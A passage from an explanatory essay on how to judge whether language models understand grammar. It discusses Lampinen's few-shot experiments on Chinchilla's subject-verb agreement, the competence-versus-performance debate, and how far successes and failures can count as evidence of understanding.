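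Eight example sentences without any nested clauses also brought Chinchilla's errors below the human rate, so the examples can't have taught the model how nested clauses work. Lampinen thinks they mainly indicated what sort of text would follow. Internet text contains jokes, hurried comments and plenty of grammatical errors, so a model that has learned to continue all of it won't necessarily continue a difficult sentence correctly.

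The model needed this help only with the harder sentences. Lampinen explains this with a fixed preference that is added to the evidence from the sentence and matters only when that evidence is weak. As an invented example, suppose the evidence for the singular verb is 3 in an easy sentence and 0.5 in a hard one, and that the model always has a preference of 1 for the plural. Using the formula from the car wash scores, the model picks the singular 88% of the time in the easy sentence, where the difference is 3 − 1 = 2, but only 38% of the time in the hard one, where it is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If a few examples raise the evidence by 2, the 38% rises to 82%.

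This is a small-scale version of the strong-prior account, so both it and the faulty-test account predict what Lampinen found. A model guessing at random would be wrong only half the time, so explaining errors on nearly 92% of items also requires some such preference.

Lampinen's result shows that Chinchilla had an ability that the original test missed. But Chinchilla was nearly always wrong on the hardest sentences when it wasn't given examples, so the result doesn't show that it would use the ability without them. The score with examples is fairer for comparing the model with trained people, but the score without them matters more to someone who wants to rely on the model as it is. The task also tests verb endings, so a model could succeed at it and still get wrong who interrupted whom.

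The explanation is less persuasive for current chat models. Chinchilla was trained only to continue text, while chat models are trained further to respond to requests. If a chat model gets a plain question wrong, it is harder to argue that it was imitating a careless forum post. Lampinen also describes later work by Misra and colleagues in which examples improved models' inferences about the properties of things, but how much they helped depended on the model and on whether other rules of thumb suggested a different answer.

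### From one answer to a verdict

A single counterexample disproves the claim that a model always gets something right, or that it never does. Claims about understanding are usually much broader than these.

A failure shows a lack of understanding only if we can rule out other explanations. The model has to know the parts, the request has to be clear, and the failure has to persist when no familiar reading competes with the correct one and when the model gets the help a person would get. Thomm and colleagues' million examples come closer to meeting these conditions than the horse and the astronaut do, but only for a model trained on nothing else. The title of Murphy and colleagues' paper makes a stronger claim, that ChatGPT does not *represent* the principles of linguistic structure. Wrong answers alone can't establish this, because several studies have found information inside models that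 their answers didn't reflect.

Inferring understanding from a success is just as risky, because a shortcut can also produce the right answer, so selectivity matters. The evidence for understanding is much stronger when a model gets both members of many minimal pairs right, in active and passive sentences, with unfamiliar participants. Even then, it supports a claim only about sentences of that kind.

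Researchers can also defend either conclusion against any evidence. Lampinen notes the criticism that claims about competence are unfalsifiable, because a defender can blame every failure on performance. A critic can likewise attribute every success to statistics. To avoid both problems, researchers can decide before the test how much help to allow and what result would count against their conclusion. Lampinen's prompts are a good example of such help, because they gave away none of the answers.

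Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, reject both the claim that language models don't really learn language and the claim that their success makes linguistic theory unnecessary. The evidence on composition supports their rejection of the first claim. Even a small transformer could improve from 1.7% to more than 70% on a structure it had never seen in that position, which it couldn't have done by memorising sentences. But the best of Sakai and colleagues' models still put four ordinary words in the wrong order or left one out about a quarter of the time, despite training on far more text.
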